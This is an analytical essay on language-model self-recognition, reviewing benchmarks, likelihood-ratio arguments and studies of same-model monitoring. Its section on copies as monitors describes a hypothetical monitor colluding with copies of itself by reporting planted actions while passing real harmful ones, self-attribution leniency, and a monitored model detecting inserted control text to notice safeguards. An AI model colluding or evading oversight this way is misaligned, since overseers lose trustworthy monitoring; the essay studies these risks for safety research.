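# Will language models come to recognize their own outputs as they grow more capable?

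## What it means for a language model to recognize its own output

Self-recognition is a language model's ability to tell text it produced from text that people or other models produced, without being told who wrote which. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers have been testing models for self-recognition since at least 2024. Some studies report that models do it well, while others find that even recent models do hardly better than guessing. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to differences in how each team posed the question.

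Whether models get better at recognizing their own output as they become more capable matters in practice as well as to science. Developers now use models to check other models' work, and the checker is often a copy of the model it checks.

### Self-recognition and situational awareness

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances in which it is running. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which borrows the term from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, describes it as the skill of working out which pieces of general knowledge apply to the model itself and its present setting, and using them when choosing what to do. A model can learn many facts from the internet about how companies train and test language models, but it also needs to apply them to its own situation. Researchers can test for this skill from behavior alone, and finding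 it does not imply that the model is conscious.

*Taken out of context* (2023) defines situational awareness more strictly. A situationally aware model knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, and it can tell which of those stages it is in now. Both kinds of knowledge must also be what philosophers call "self-locating", meaning that the model knows the facts apply to itself. Brad Pitt, for example, may know various facts about Brad Pitt without knowing that he is Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model without self-locating knowledge could explain how to get a high score on a safety evaluation but never apply the explanation to the evaluation it is taking. The survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) also requires a model to act on what it has inferred about its situation.

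Recognizing one's own text is a small case of self-locating knowledge. Suppose a model has learned that models of its type favor short paragraphs and a certain kind of opening. To identify a page as its own, it has to notice those traits and also know that the description applies to itself. Knowing whether it wrote the page gives it some information about its circumstances, such as whether the page came from a user, another copy of the model or someone running a test. The Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of more than 13,000 questions in seven categories, includes a self-recognition task for this reason.

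*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reuses this self-recognition task but lists it under self-awareness, reserving "situational awareness" for a model's grasp of its environment. Two benchmarks can therefore both report a score for situational awareness when only one of those scores covers self-recognition.

### Copies as monitors

A same-model monitor is a copy of a model that judges whether that model's outputs are safe or correct. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways such monitors are already used. A coding agent writes a change to a program and then reviews its own request to merge it. An assistant that uses software tools decides whether the step it has just proposed is safe to execute. Some safety pipelines have a model critique its own answer before the user sees it.

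A copy of a model is an attractive monitor because it is as capable as the model it monitors, so it can in principle follow whatever that model is doing. A weaker monitor might miss a subtle bug or a well-hidden trick. A copy is also easy to set up, since the developer already has the model running and needs little more than a second prompt.

A model that can recognize a copy's work as its own might judge it too leniently. St. Amand and colleagues distinguish biased judgment from collusion, and the two require very different things of the monitor. Collusion is more alarming but, so far, more hypothetical. In a scenario that Khullar and colleagues take from earlier work, a misaligned monitor (one pursuing aims its developers did not intend) does not report a harmful action when it infers that the action came from another copy of itself and not from an evaluation. This scenario depends on recognition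 because developers can plant dangerous-looking actions to check that a monitor reports them. A monitor that approved everything would fail the check, but one that could tell a copy's real output from planted text could report the planted actions and let the rest through.

A model can be biased toward its own output without such a plan. Khullar and colleagues found that models tend to rate an action as safer or more correct when the layout of the conversation implies that they took it. The researchers call this self-attribution bias.

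Self-recognition could also help a model that is being monitored. AI control studies how to use a model safely even if it is working against its developers. Some of its methods insert text from a weaker model into the untrusted model's context. The text may be an edit that removes something dangerous, or bait that tests how the model behaves. St. Amand and colleagues point out that a model with robust self-recognition could tell its own reasoning from the inserted text, and so notice the safeguard.

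Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) also see value in the ability. In *Know Thyself?*, they argue that a model cannot be accountable for outputs it does not recognize as its own, and that people will not trust systems that cannot take responsibility for their mistakes. The argument relies heavily on an analogy with human relationships. For most purposes, a log of which model wrote what would establish responsibility more reliably than the model's own judgment.

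### Authorship without memory

A language model can't remember writing a text, as a person who finds an old letter often can. Its weights (the numbers set during training) do not change as it talks to people, and a new conversation contains nothing from earlier ones unless someone pastes it in. Li and colleagues therefore define self-recognition as recognizing one's own traces without contextual memory. People, by contrast, scored 100% on the self-recognition task when Li and colleagues piloted their benchmark on them.

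A language model must infer authorship from the text itself or from its context. Clues in the text include its vocabulary, length, formatting and general quality. Context helps because chat models read a conversation as a series of turns labeled as the user's or the assistant's, and text in the assistant's turns is by convention the model's own. However, anyone who controls the input can break this convention by putting other text there.

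### Four tasks that share a name

Studies of self-recognition have asked models to do at least four different things, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

Telling AI text from human text requires the least self-knowledge. A model can do it by claiming any text that looks like chatbot prose, including the work of other chatbots. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked the chat version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B whether it had written one-sentence news summaries, with about thirty in each condition. At ordinary sampling settings, the model put a probability of roughly 0.85 to 0.88 on having written its own summaries and close to zero on having written the human ones. But it was similarly confident that it had written summaries by its base model, the network before the training that turned it into an assistant. A comparison with human text alone would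 therefore have made its self-recognition look excellent.

Such a shortcut is less likely to help a model tell its own text from another model's. The text does contain enough information to distinguish them. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained neural networks on 10,000 responses from each of several models and tested them on 1,000 more, and these classifiers identified the source with high accuracy for every combination of models. But the classifiers had learned from thousands of labeled examples, while a language model asked the same question without preparation has seen none. Bai and colleagues also separate a yes-or-no question about authorship from the harder task of naming the author from a list of ten models. A model might fail the harder task because it knows little about the other nine, so that failure alone would not prove that it can't recognize its own style.

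Outputs are even harder to tell apart when they come from models in the same family. Models from one developer usually form a family and share much of their training. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), a simple statistical classifier identified the family behind a text 80.4% of the time but the individual model only 49.6% of the time. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* also reports that members of a family are harder to distinguish, though its classifiers stayed well above chance. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that language models identify models from their own family much better than models from other families. A model could thus recognize its family's style and still mistake another family member's text for its own. For a developer, replacing a copy of a model with a smaller model from the same family may not remove leniency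 that depends on family resemblance.

It is also unclear what should count as "self". The five earlier studies that St. Amand and colleagues compare all take it to mean the same model. G. shows that this definition can be too coarse. He also had the Llama model write summaries in character, with instructions such as "You are a pirate", and then asked it in its normal assistant role whether it had written them. Its probability of claiming authorship was 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's, although the same weights had produced both. At least in this experiment, the model recognized the voice of its default assistant character, so a monitor of this type might fail to identify text from its own weights as its own if a prompt had changed the voice enough.

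The remaining task is to notice that someone else wrote part of one's own answer. Researchers often start a model's reply for it, or rewrite one of its earlier turns, to see how it continues. The inserted text is called a prefill. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, study whether models can tell prefills from their own text. They first collected questions on which a model's preference stayed the same through several rewordings, such as whether it prefers indie games or blockbusters. Then they inserted an argument, often for the option the model normally rejects, let the model continue, and asked whether any of its earlier content had come from outside. They separately measured whether the model drifted back to its usual answer. Models often did so without reporting any inserted text.

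*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) draws a similar distinction between implicit and explicit recognition. A model's predictions become more certain when it reads its own text, even if nothing it says reflects this. It can also state that a reply contains a prefill, and the paper found that this explicit report relies on a different mechanism.

Prefills are also special because a model judging one within the same conversation has more than the words to go on. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, put the out-of-place word "bread" into a reply by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the model's next reply described the word as an accident. When he repeated the test but added a representation of "bread" to the model's activations (its internal numerical states) before the word appeared, the model's reply described the word as intended.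 The model had evidently used its earlier internal state to determine whether the word was its own. Lindsey stresses that abilities of this kind are highly unreliable in the models he tested. They would also not help a separate copy of the model reading the same transcript, because it would have the words but not the original internal states.

### Formats and scores

Most experiments use one of two formats. In the pairwise format, the model receives two texts, one of them its own, and must choose the one it wrote. In the individual format, it receives a single text and must classify it as its own or not. St. Amand and colleagues use both. Their pairwise prompt is "Which response is your original output?", and they present each pair twice, with the order reversed, in case the model favors whichever text comes first. In the individual format, they tell the model that half the texts in the pool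 are its own, ask "Is this response your original output?", and swap the meanings of the two possible answers on a second pass.

Guessing scores 50% in the pairwise format, and also in the individual format when half of the texts are the model's own. The formats still differ in difficulty, because a pair gives the model about twice as much text and lets it compare styles. A pair also makes it easy for the model to claim whichever text seems better. This habit, known as the quality heuristic, can look like self-recognition when the other author is a weaker model.

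Plain accuracy is misleading when the numbers of a model's own texts and other texts are unequal. Bai and colleagues gave each model 1,000 texts, of which 100 were its own. A model that always answers "no" is right about the other 900, so it is 90% accurate without recognizing any of its own. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the model's accuracy on its own texts and its accuracy on everyone else's. For the model that always answers "no", these are 0% and 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

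Balanced accuracy also limits the credit a model gets for doing well on only one kind of case. In the main experiment by Wang and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 caught between 9% and 35% of the prefills that opposed its preferences and never flagged an untouched answer, which gives a balanced accuracy of only 55% to 68%. Under the strongest prompting the team tried, the same model caught 95% of the insertions into its reasoning, so a low score can partly reflect poor prompting.

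A model's self-recognition is reliable if its balanced accuracy is high in both formats and across subjects as different as news summaries, computer code and casual conversation, and if it stays high when the comparison text is as good as the model's own. It is reliable by default if the model achieves this without being trained for the task or given worked examples in the prompt. With examples, a model could match their pattern without already being able to recognize its own style.

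The accuracy a model needs depends on how it uses self-recognition. Suppose a monitor with a balanced accuracy of 60% reviews equal numbers of real actions by a copy of itself and planted ones. It would misjudge the origin of four in ten. If it tried to shield its copy by approving the actions it attributed to that copy, it would also approve many of the planted ones and expose what it was doing. A monitor that is merely lenient can do damage at any level of accuracy, but selective collusion requires accuracy much closer to 100%.

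## Theoretical reasons for and against growth

A language model has no memory of writing a text, but it assigns a probability to every text. As it reads or writes, it gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that appear gives the probability that the model would have written exactly this text in reply to this prompt. Anyone who has these probabilities for two models can test which of them wrote a text, and the test gets stronger as the text gets longer.

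### The likelihood-ratio argument

Call the model's distribution P and a rival's distribution Q. Suppose that one of the two wrote the text, with even odds at the start. If the text is ten times as probable under P as under Q, the odds become 10 to 1 that the model wrote it. Taking the logarithm of this ratio turns a product over tokens into a sum:

log [P(text) / Q(text)] = Σ log [P(token) / Q(token)]

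Each token's probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before it, so every token adds a little evidence for one author or the other.

When the text comes from P, the average log ratio per token is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P||Q), which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) defines the difference between two language models this way. It estimates the divergence for eight models by having each one answer 10,000 prompts and comparing how probable the answers are under the model that wrote them and under the others. The divergence adds up over the text, though not necessarily at a steady rate. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) has to assume that the expected log ratio is the same at every position to estimate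 the divergence from a single long text.

An invented example shows how quickly small differences accumulate. Suppose the divergence is 0.02 nats per token, where each nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A text of 250 tokens then gives 0.02 × 250 = 5 nats on average, which takes a judge from even odds to about 148 to 1. If the models were more alike and the divergence were half as large, the same text would give 2.5 nats, or about 12 to 1, and the judge would need 500 tokens to reach 148 to 1.

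Individual texts will vary around these averages, and some will look more like the rival's work. Oyama and colleagues use the fact that when two distributions are close, the variance of the log ratio is about twice the divergence. If the evidence also follows a bell curve, an ideal judge in the invented example would classify about 94% of single texts correctly, or 87% at half the divergence. Given one text from each model, it would pick the right one about 99% of the time, or 94% at half the divergence, so even an ideal judge should do better in the pairwise format.

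Real models probably differ by more than this. At roughly four bytes per token, the invented 0.02 nats per token is about 0.007 bits per byte. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimates a divergence of about 0.1 bits per byte between versions of one small model that differed only in the random seed used in training. The median was 0.40 between a model and its fine-tuned version, 0.95 between models of the same type, such as two Llama models, and 2.2 between models picked regardless of type. These figures are approximations based on passages from a general text collection. Two chat models answering the same question could be much closer.

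An outside system can already attribute texts of about this length by comparing likelihoods. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces ATLAS, which identifies whether a text came from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral or Llama family. For each family, ATLAS has a small add-on trained to make an existing language model better at predicting that family's text. It compares, token by token, how well the five adapted models predict a new text, and caps each token's influence so that a few odd words cannot decide the result. On texts of 90 to 220 words, it named the right family 99.7% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

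### What the model would need to run the test itself

ATLAS reads the probabilities directly and compares them using a fixed rule. A language model asked "did you write this?" has to do something equivalent internally, then base its answer on the result. G. and Lindsey found a split between implicit and explicit recognition, so having the probabilities does not guarantee that a model will do this. Tran (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, similarly found six models that had an internal mark on their own messages but did not recognize them.

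To recognize its own text from probabilities, a model also needs the right distribution P, which depends on the prompt. A judge often sees an answer without the instructions that produced it. Oyama and colleagues examined 552 models and found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt, or repeating the prompt, systematically shifted the probabilities of fixed responses. A copy of the model that lacks the original prompt is therefore comparing the text with a somewhat different distribution from the one that generated it.

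Knowing Q is harder still. A high probability under P alone is weak evidence that a model wrote a text, since some texts are easy for every model to predict. For example, a model that has memorized the Declaration of Independence will assign a high probability to almost every word, but so will other models. G. found that Llama 3.1 70B correctly denied writing such texts, so it was not simply claiming every text it could predict well. But it has no direct access to another model's probabilities, so it is unclear what it was comparing the texts with.

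G. had the model judge authorship while playing different characters. For characters far from its usual voice, such as a pirate or a dragon, the best predictor of whether it claimed a text was how much easier the text was to predict for the character than for the default assistant. When he tested 23 candidates as the point of comparison, the assistant ranked in the top three for seven of the eight most distinctive characters. In its default role, however, the model had no comparable reference. G. tried the base model, but it did not work as one. He suggests that the model performs an approximate likelihood-ratio test, but he calls this interpretation speculative, and he studied only one model. The interpretation also does not explain Q when an ordinary assistant judges another assistant's work, which is the case that matters most for monitoring.

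None of this implies that the divergence itself grows with capability. But a more capable model might make better use of its own probabilities, or predict more accurately how other models write. The case for growth therefore depends on how training and deployment lead models to use the evidence.

### Reasons to expect growth

Pretraining gives a model no reason to recognize itself. G. and Lindsey point out that a model in pretraining predicts text that others wrote, and its predictions never affect what it reads next. Post-training can change this through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a whole answer, each token becomes part of its own input, and good answers are rewarded. A model that treats the earlier part of an answer as its own work can rely on the plan behind it. If this drives self-recognition, self-recognition should grow as developers devote a larger share of training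 to the model's own outputs.

However, G. and Lindsey also found that implicit recognition appears after supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse answers) even when the model did not write the training texts, so the effect does not depend on a model learning from its own outputs. They suggest that training mainly on the assistant's turns, or on answers people selected for quality, may matter more. Both have been part of post-training for years, so if they are right, a further shift toward reinforcement learning might add less than the incentive argument implies.

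Long tasks provide another incentive for self-recognition. Tran notes that models now act as agents that read and write their own records, in contexts that also contain text from users, documents and tools. An agent returning to a project folder might find a note that the tests have passed. It can move on if it wrote the note after running the tests, but it should check if the note came from a web page it downloaded. St. Amand and colleagues add that self-recognition may help models cooperate on shared tasks and resist attacks in which someone inserts false assistant messages to make it look as though the model has already agreed to harmful requests.

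But agents can often find out who wrote a text in easier ways. Turn labels, file names and logs usually identify the author, and an agent that relies on them doesn't need to learn its own style. The incentive to learn it is strong only where labels are missing or forged. Within a single conversation, the agent may also be able to check a text against its earlier intentions, as in Lindsey's experiment. An agent that can do this doesn't need Q, but a separate copy of the agent can't make the same check.

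Published text could help a copy recognize the model's outputs from the words alone. St. Amand and colleagues note that pretraining data now includes machine-written text, comparisons of it with human writing, and much discussion of AI. Each new model can be trained on more of this material than the last. Labeled examples of other chatbots' answers would give it some information about Q, and commentary on the habits of its own model family would help it identify features of P.

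### Reasons to doubt it

Published text can teach a model how its predecessors wrote but not how it will write, because developers collect most of its pretraining data before the finished model has written anything. When Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS on the oldest of four versions from each family and tested it on the three later ones, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 84.3%, and to 74.3% when the kind of writing was also new. A family's style therefore carries over only partly to later versions. A model that learned its style from its predecessors might also mistake their writing for its own. Post-training does expose a model to its current outputs, but usually without showing it another model's text for comparison or asking it which model wrote each text.

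Developers may also train models not to claim authorship. They could reasonably do so because "I can't tell whether I wrote this" is often the honest answer for a model without memory. This training would change the model's answers but wouldn't necessarily remove its ability to distinguish its own text from others'. Scores on direct questions could then stay flat or even fall while the underlying ability improved.

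The remaining objection is that models are coming to write more alike, which would shrink the differences the test depends on. The best-known evidence is from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). *Artificial Hivemind* collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, then used a separate system to convert the answers into vectors that are closer together when the answers are more similar in meaning. The average similarity between answers from different models was between 71% and 82%. Some answers also shared exact wording. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a social media page.

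Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data sources and training on other models' output as possible causes, but they establish neither. Ko and colleagues' work makes the second cause more plausible. When they applied ATLAS to models trained on a known "teacher" model's answers, it identified the correct teacher every time, so training on another model's text evidently transfers some of that model's style.

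*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the original study by Jiang and colleagues lacks a suitable baseline. That study compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of only about 0.11. But two answers to one request will share a topic, length and tone even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues selected pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed the 0.8 threshold that Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence.

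An effect remains after this correction, since the original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often. But each of those pairs came from a single model answering the same request repeatedly. A model that repeats itself is easier to recognize if other models repeat something different. The more relevant measure is how many models contributed to the 50 most similar answers among all 1,250 answers to a request. Jiang and colleagues found about eight. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the number would be one if the models' answers never mixed and about 22 if they mixed completely. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't settle whether models are diverse.

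The hivemind evidence has two further weaknesses for self-recognition. It covers a single point in time, so it cannot show that models have become more alike. It also measures mainly what answers mean, whereas a likelihood ratio uses every token. Two models may both compare time to a river and still differ in their punctuation, sentence length and choice of connecting words. The two kinds of similarity are related, since Oyama and colleagues found that models with more similar answers also tended to have a smaller divergence. But ATLAS's 99.7% came from families answering identical prompts, so shared ideas had clearly not erased the evidence. Convergence is best seen as increasing the amount of text a judge needs, with twice as many tokens required if the divergence halves.

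### Where situational awareness comes in

General situational awareness could help a model judge both how likely it would be to write a given text and how likely other authors would be to write it. A model that knows its own name can apply to itself what it has read about its family's style. If it knows which other chatbots are widely used, it can form some idea of who else might have written the text. It can also use its surroundings, for instance by inferring that a draft in its own working folder is probably its own.

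This knowledge may nevertheless be too general to help. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues that language models describe themselves in generic terms. A model may describe its writing as clear, balanced and well organized, but that description would also fit most other models. A trait equally common under P and Q does not change the likelihood ratio. Knowing the names of models can even mislead. According to St. Amand and colleagues, the models in Bai and colleagues' tests tended to attribute text to well-known model families regardless of its source.

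Li and colleagues describe self-recognition as based on regularities in the text. A model might use these to recognize its own output without being able to name itself or its developer, so situational awareness and self-recognition could grow at quite different rates.

### What each argument predicts

These arguments are more usefully tested by their predictions about where accuracy should rise or fall when the texts are similar in quality. A rise in accuracy with capability would not by itself show which argument is right, and it might not show self-recognition at all, because models could be relying on the quality heuristic.

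| Argument | What researchers should observe if it is right |
|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | Accuracy rises with the length of the text and with the difference between the two models. |
| Models cannot use their own probabilities when asked | Measurements inside a model separate its text from others' text even when its answers are close to chance. |
| Post-training creates the ability | Post-trained models succeed where base models of the same size fail. |
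| Long tasks create the ability | Models trained as agents outperform equally capable chat models, even after researchers remove labels that identify the author. |
| Published text teaches models their style | Models from widely discussed families do better, and do worse when a new version changes its style. |
| Training data predates the model's outputs | Models claim their predecessors' text as their own. |
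| Developers train models not to claim authorship | Models answer "no" to single texts but choose correctly when they must pick one of two. |
| Models are converging | Accuracy against rivals of the same generation falls over time, while accuracy against human text holds up. |
| Situational awareness drives self-recognition | Models that know more about themselves recognize their text better than equally capable models that know less. |

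## Self-recognition tasks in benchmarks of situational awareness

Benchmarks test the same models for situational awareness and self-recognition, so they could show directly whether the two grow together. However, the self-recognition task in the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD; Laine et al., 2024), which AwarenessBench shares, compares a model's own text only with human text. A model can therefore do well just by telling AI text from human text, and models have recently become much better at that.

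### The continuation task

In SAD's self-recognition task, the model reads the opening of a human-written passage and writes a plausible continuation, which it later has to tell apart from the original. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) reused SAD's passages, which come from the European Union's AI Act, Reddit and other sources, in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*. They report that Laine and colleagues found self-recognition in several larger models but not in Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta.

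Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng had reported self-recognition in that small model when the texts were summaries of news articles. Ackerman and Panickssery describe continuation as the harder task. A likely reason is that a good continuation imitates its source. A chat model can summarize an article in its usual style, but to continue an angry Reddit post it has to suppress some of the habits that would identify it.

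Self-recognition scores are hard to compare over time because each model judges text that it wrote itself, so its score depends on its writing as well as its judgment. A newer model might score higher because it knows its style better, or only because its style is easier to spot. It might score lower because it has become better at imitating people.

Some passages may also let a model identify its own text without any knowledge of its own style. The AI Act is public, so a model that was trained on it and remembers it well could recognize the original continuation and pick the other text as its own by elimination.

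AI Digest's *AIs are becoming more self-aware. Here's why that matters* reports that overall scores on SAD-lite, a shortened version of SAD, rose by roughly 15 percentage points in about a year. But the overall score combines questions on many topics, so it could have risen as much without any change in self-recognition.

### The "who" and "groups" tasks

Li and colleagues adapted SAD's self-recognition task for AwarenessBench, which tests 18 models on 15 cognitive functions. The functions range from keeping track of one's own reasoning to judging what is polite in a particular country. Self-recognition accounts for 1,200 of the benchmark's 14,381 test items.

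To make an item, the researchers give a model the first 128 characters (about 20 words) of a human text and have the model continue it. They pair this continuation with the human original and label the two authors Entity 1 and Entity 2. They then give the model one of two tasks.

In the "who" task, the model reads the opening of a text and continuations by two entities, and must say which entity it is. Suppose the opening is from a forum post about a fern that turned brown after its owner repotted it. Entity 1 continues, "Turns out the pot had no drainage hole. Eight years of keeping plants and I never once checked." Entity 2 continues, "It was a gentle reminder that plants, like people, need time to adjust to change." If the model wrote the sentence about adjusting to change, the correct answer is Entity 2.

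In the "groups" task, the model sees the same pair, then must match two new texts to the two entities. The new texts might continue a story about a missed train. The first might be "I sat on my suitcase and ate the sandwiches I'd packed for my sister," and the second "As the train faded from view, she realized that some journeys begin with a missed connection." The model should assign the first to Entity 1 and the second to Entity 2.

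A model can solve the "groups" task without realizing that it is one of the entities, just as a person with no connection to either text could. The human originals come from many writers, so they share no consistent personal style, only the fact that people wrote them. The task therefore measures whether a model can sort human text from AI text after seeing one example of each.

The "who" task requires only a little self-knowledge. The model has to identify itself as an AI and pick out the text that an AI probably wrote. Nearly every chat model learns in post-training to describe itself as an AI, so the hard part is mostly picking out the AI text.

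### What the scores show

Guessing scores 50% on both tasks. Of the 18 models, only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 50 on all the benchmark's functions, so it did better than chance at self-recognition. Other models may also have beaten chance at self-recognition and scored 50 or lower only on other functions.

Li and colleagues also calculate how far the average model got from chance toward a perfect score, which was between 22% and 46% of the way on most functions. The only functions beyond that range were understanding what an AI cannot do or experience and recognizing attempts at misuse. With chance at 50%, the average score for self-recognition was therefore at most about 73%.

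A model could reach that level without recognizing itself. If the "who" and "groups" tasks count equally, a model that matched every text correctly in "groups" but guessed in "who" would score 75%.

AwarenessBench includes older and newer models from several developers, but they often differ in size as well as age, which makes it difficult to isolate a trend across generations. Anthropic's models, for example, are Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, and the larger Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 from 2025. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B are closer in size, but a single pair could not establish a trend. The newest models in the benchmark date from August 2025, almost a year before Li and colleagues published it in July 2026.

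Older models may also score lower for reasons unrelated to recognition. Li and colleagues warn that models that follow instructions poorly are often unsuitable for the benchmark. When they tested Centaur, a version of Llama trained to predict how people behave in psychology experiments, it answered a three-option question by reciting the alphabet. They left Centaur out of their results, but milder problems with following instructions could still lower the scores of the weak models they kept.

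A model's willingness to answer can also affect its score. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in his introspection experiments. Versions with the same pretraining that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals did better. Rising scores on questions about the self could therefore partly reflect changes in how developers train models to talk about themselves.

Only three people produced the perfect human score in the pilot by Li and colleagues, who present self-recognition as easy for people. They then dropped the task from their main study of 36 participants and credited every human group with a perfect score on it. They do not explain what the three people had to recognize. If it was their own writing, the participants could have remembered producing it.

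The weakest human group's 50.6% lead over the median model on self-awareness depends partly on this assumed score. The human groups have scores for only two of the four self-awareness functions, self-recognition and knowing which questions they can answer. If the two count equally, the assumed score, which is based on the pilot, makes up half of the human self-awareness score.

### Self-recognition and overall awareness

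AwarenessBench's overall score is a poor measure of self-recognition, which contributes only one sixteenth of the total. Self-recognition is one of four functions within self-awareness, which is one of four equally weighted dimensions. A model that went from guessing to perfect self-recognition would gain about 3 points overall. The 18 models' overall scores range from 45.8 to 66.1, so most of that spread must come from other functions.

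Li and colleagues found that most functions improve as overall awareness does. They name two exceptions, monitoring one's own reasoning and keeping a stable self-image. Self-recognition is not among them, which implies that it correlates positively with overall awareness. This is weak support for the idea that awareness helps a model recognize its own text. With 18 models, a correlation must reach about 0.47 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The test also assumes that the models are independent, but many belong to the same families.

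General capability could also explain the correlation. Larger and more advanced models tended to have higher overall scores, and they might be better at self-recognition simply because they are more capable. Much of the overall score also has little to do with a model's knowledge of itself. Some items test whether a model can tell what a character in a story believes, and others test whether it can plan how to stack colored blocks. Correlations between individual functions ranged from −0.70 to 0.91, so doing well on one often doesn't predict doing well on another.

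A better test would use the benchmark's stage-judgment items, which Li and colleagues also adapted from SAD. In these, a model must infer whether it received a text during training, testing or ordinary use. Researchers could check whether models that do well on these items recognize their own text better than equally capable models that do worse on them.

Models with similar general ability do seem to differ enough in awareness for such a comparison. Li and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B have nearly identical Elo scores (ratings based on people's votes between pairs of answers), but that their overall awareness scores differ by 24.2. This can't be a difference in points on the full benchmark, because the best and worst of all 18 models are only 20.3 points apart.

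The 24.2 figure may be a percentage of one model's score. DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.2, so a 24.2% difference would be 12.5 or 15.5 points, depending on which model is the base. The two models are 17.0 points apart in an appendix table, though its scores don't match those in the main text. Even the smallest of these gaps is more than half the full range of the models' scores, so the example still supports the claim that Elo is an imperfect guide to overall awareness, but it doesn't show whether Elo predicts self-recognition.

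### The rise in detecting AI text

A model's score on the "who" task depends heavily on how well it can tell AI text from human text. In an informal 2026 test, the blogger n8programs found that this ability had risen steeply (*AI Has an Eye for AI*). Models gave one-word verdicts on 50 passages by people and 50 AI-generated counterparts, with reasoning turned off where possible.

GPT-4 was right 52% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Among models from the spring and summer of 2025, GPT-4.1 scored 71%, Claude Opus 4 scored 69% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62%. By early 2026, both the GPT and Claude series had passed 90%. Alibaba's Qwen Plus series improved later but faster, from 55% to 83% between two releases two months apart.

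With 100 passages, the margin of error is about 10 points for a score near 50% and 6 points for a score near 90%. The overall rise is much too large to be noise, but the sample is too small to rank the three models from 2025. n8programs discloses that Pangram, a company that makes an AI-text detector, supplied the credits to run the models and that its chief executive suggested the idea. The passages came from Pangram's public dataset.

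Results on a larger set of 1,526 passages are some evidence that newer models' success was not limited to easy cases. n8programs chose passages that another model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, had misclassified twice. Without examples or reasoning, GPT-5.5 classified 86.8% of them correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 72.9% correctly.

Accuracy probably rose because newer models were trained on more AI text. When n8programs added four labeled examples of each kind of writing to the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy increased from 52% to 85%. GPT-4 could evidently tell the two kinds apart but had not learned in training what AI writing looked like.

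GPT-4's improvement also matters for the "groups" task, which supplies an example from each author. One example is less helpful than four, and the prompt doesn't identify which author is the AI, but the task doesn't require that information. An older model with no information about how chatbots write could still do fairly well by comparing the new texts with the examples.

The effect on the "who" task could be larger. A model could score well by always claiming whichever of the two texts looks more like AI writing, even if it couldn't tell its own writing from another chatbot's. If its accuracy at classifying single passages rose from 52% to 90%, its "who" score should rise from about 53% to about 96%, assuming that the evidence follows a bell curve. The exact numbers would differ for AwarenessBench's texts, which have to continue a human opening.

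### Changing the comparison text

Ackerman and Panickssery provide more direct evidence that the human comparison makes the task easier. They showed single texts to Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small chat model, and asked whether it had written each one. They counted a success when the model gave a higher probability of "yes" to its own text than to the human one. On SAD's passages it succeeded 65.8% of the time, its best result across four collections of text. The base version of the model scored 48.5%.

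Ackerman and Panickssery argue that if the chat model were judging texts only by how familiar they seemed, the base model should have done just as well. They conclude that the chat model probably learned its own style during post-training. The base model's failure is evidence against an explanation based on simple familiarity with human writing. However, post-training also teaches a model how assistants in general write, so a chat model could reject human text even if it couldn't distinguish its own writing from that of other assistants.

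Ackerman and Panickssery noticed that Llama's answers were usually longer than the human ones and that the model was using length as a clue. They then cut all the texts to the same length and presented them in pairs. Llama could still tell its own text from a person's, though in most cases less accurately. But it mostly lost its ability to tell its own text from that of other chat models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.

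Ackerman and Panickssery see this pattern as consistent with true self-recognition, because similar post-training could make chat models hard to tell apart. The pattern is equally consistent with a model that recognizes only the style that assistants share. A monitor like this might be lenient toward AI text in general, but it could not pick out text written by its own copies.

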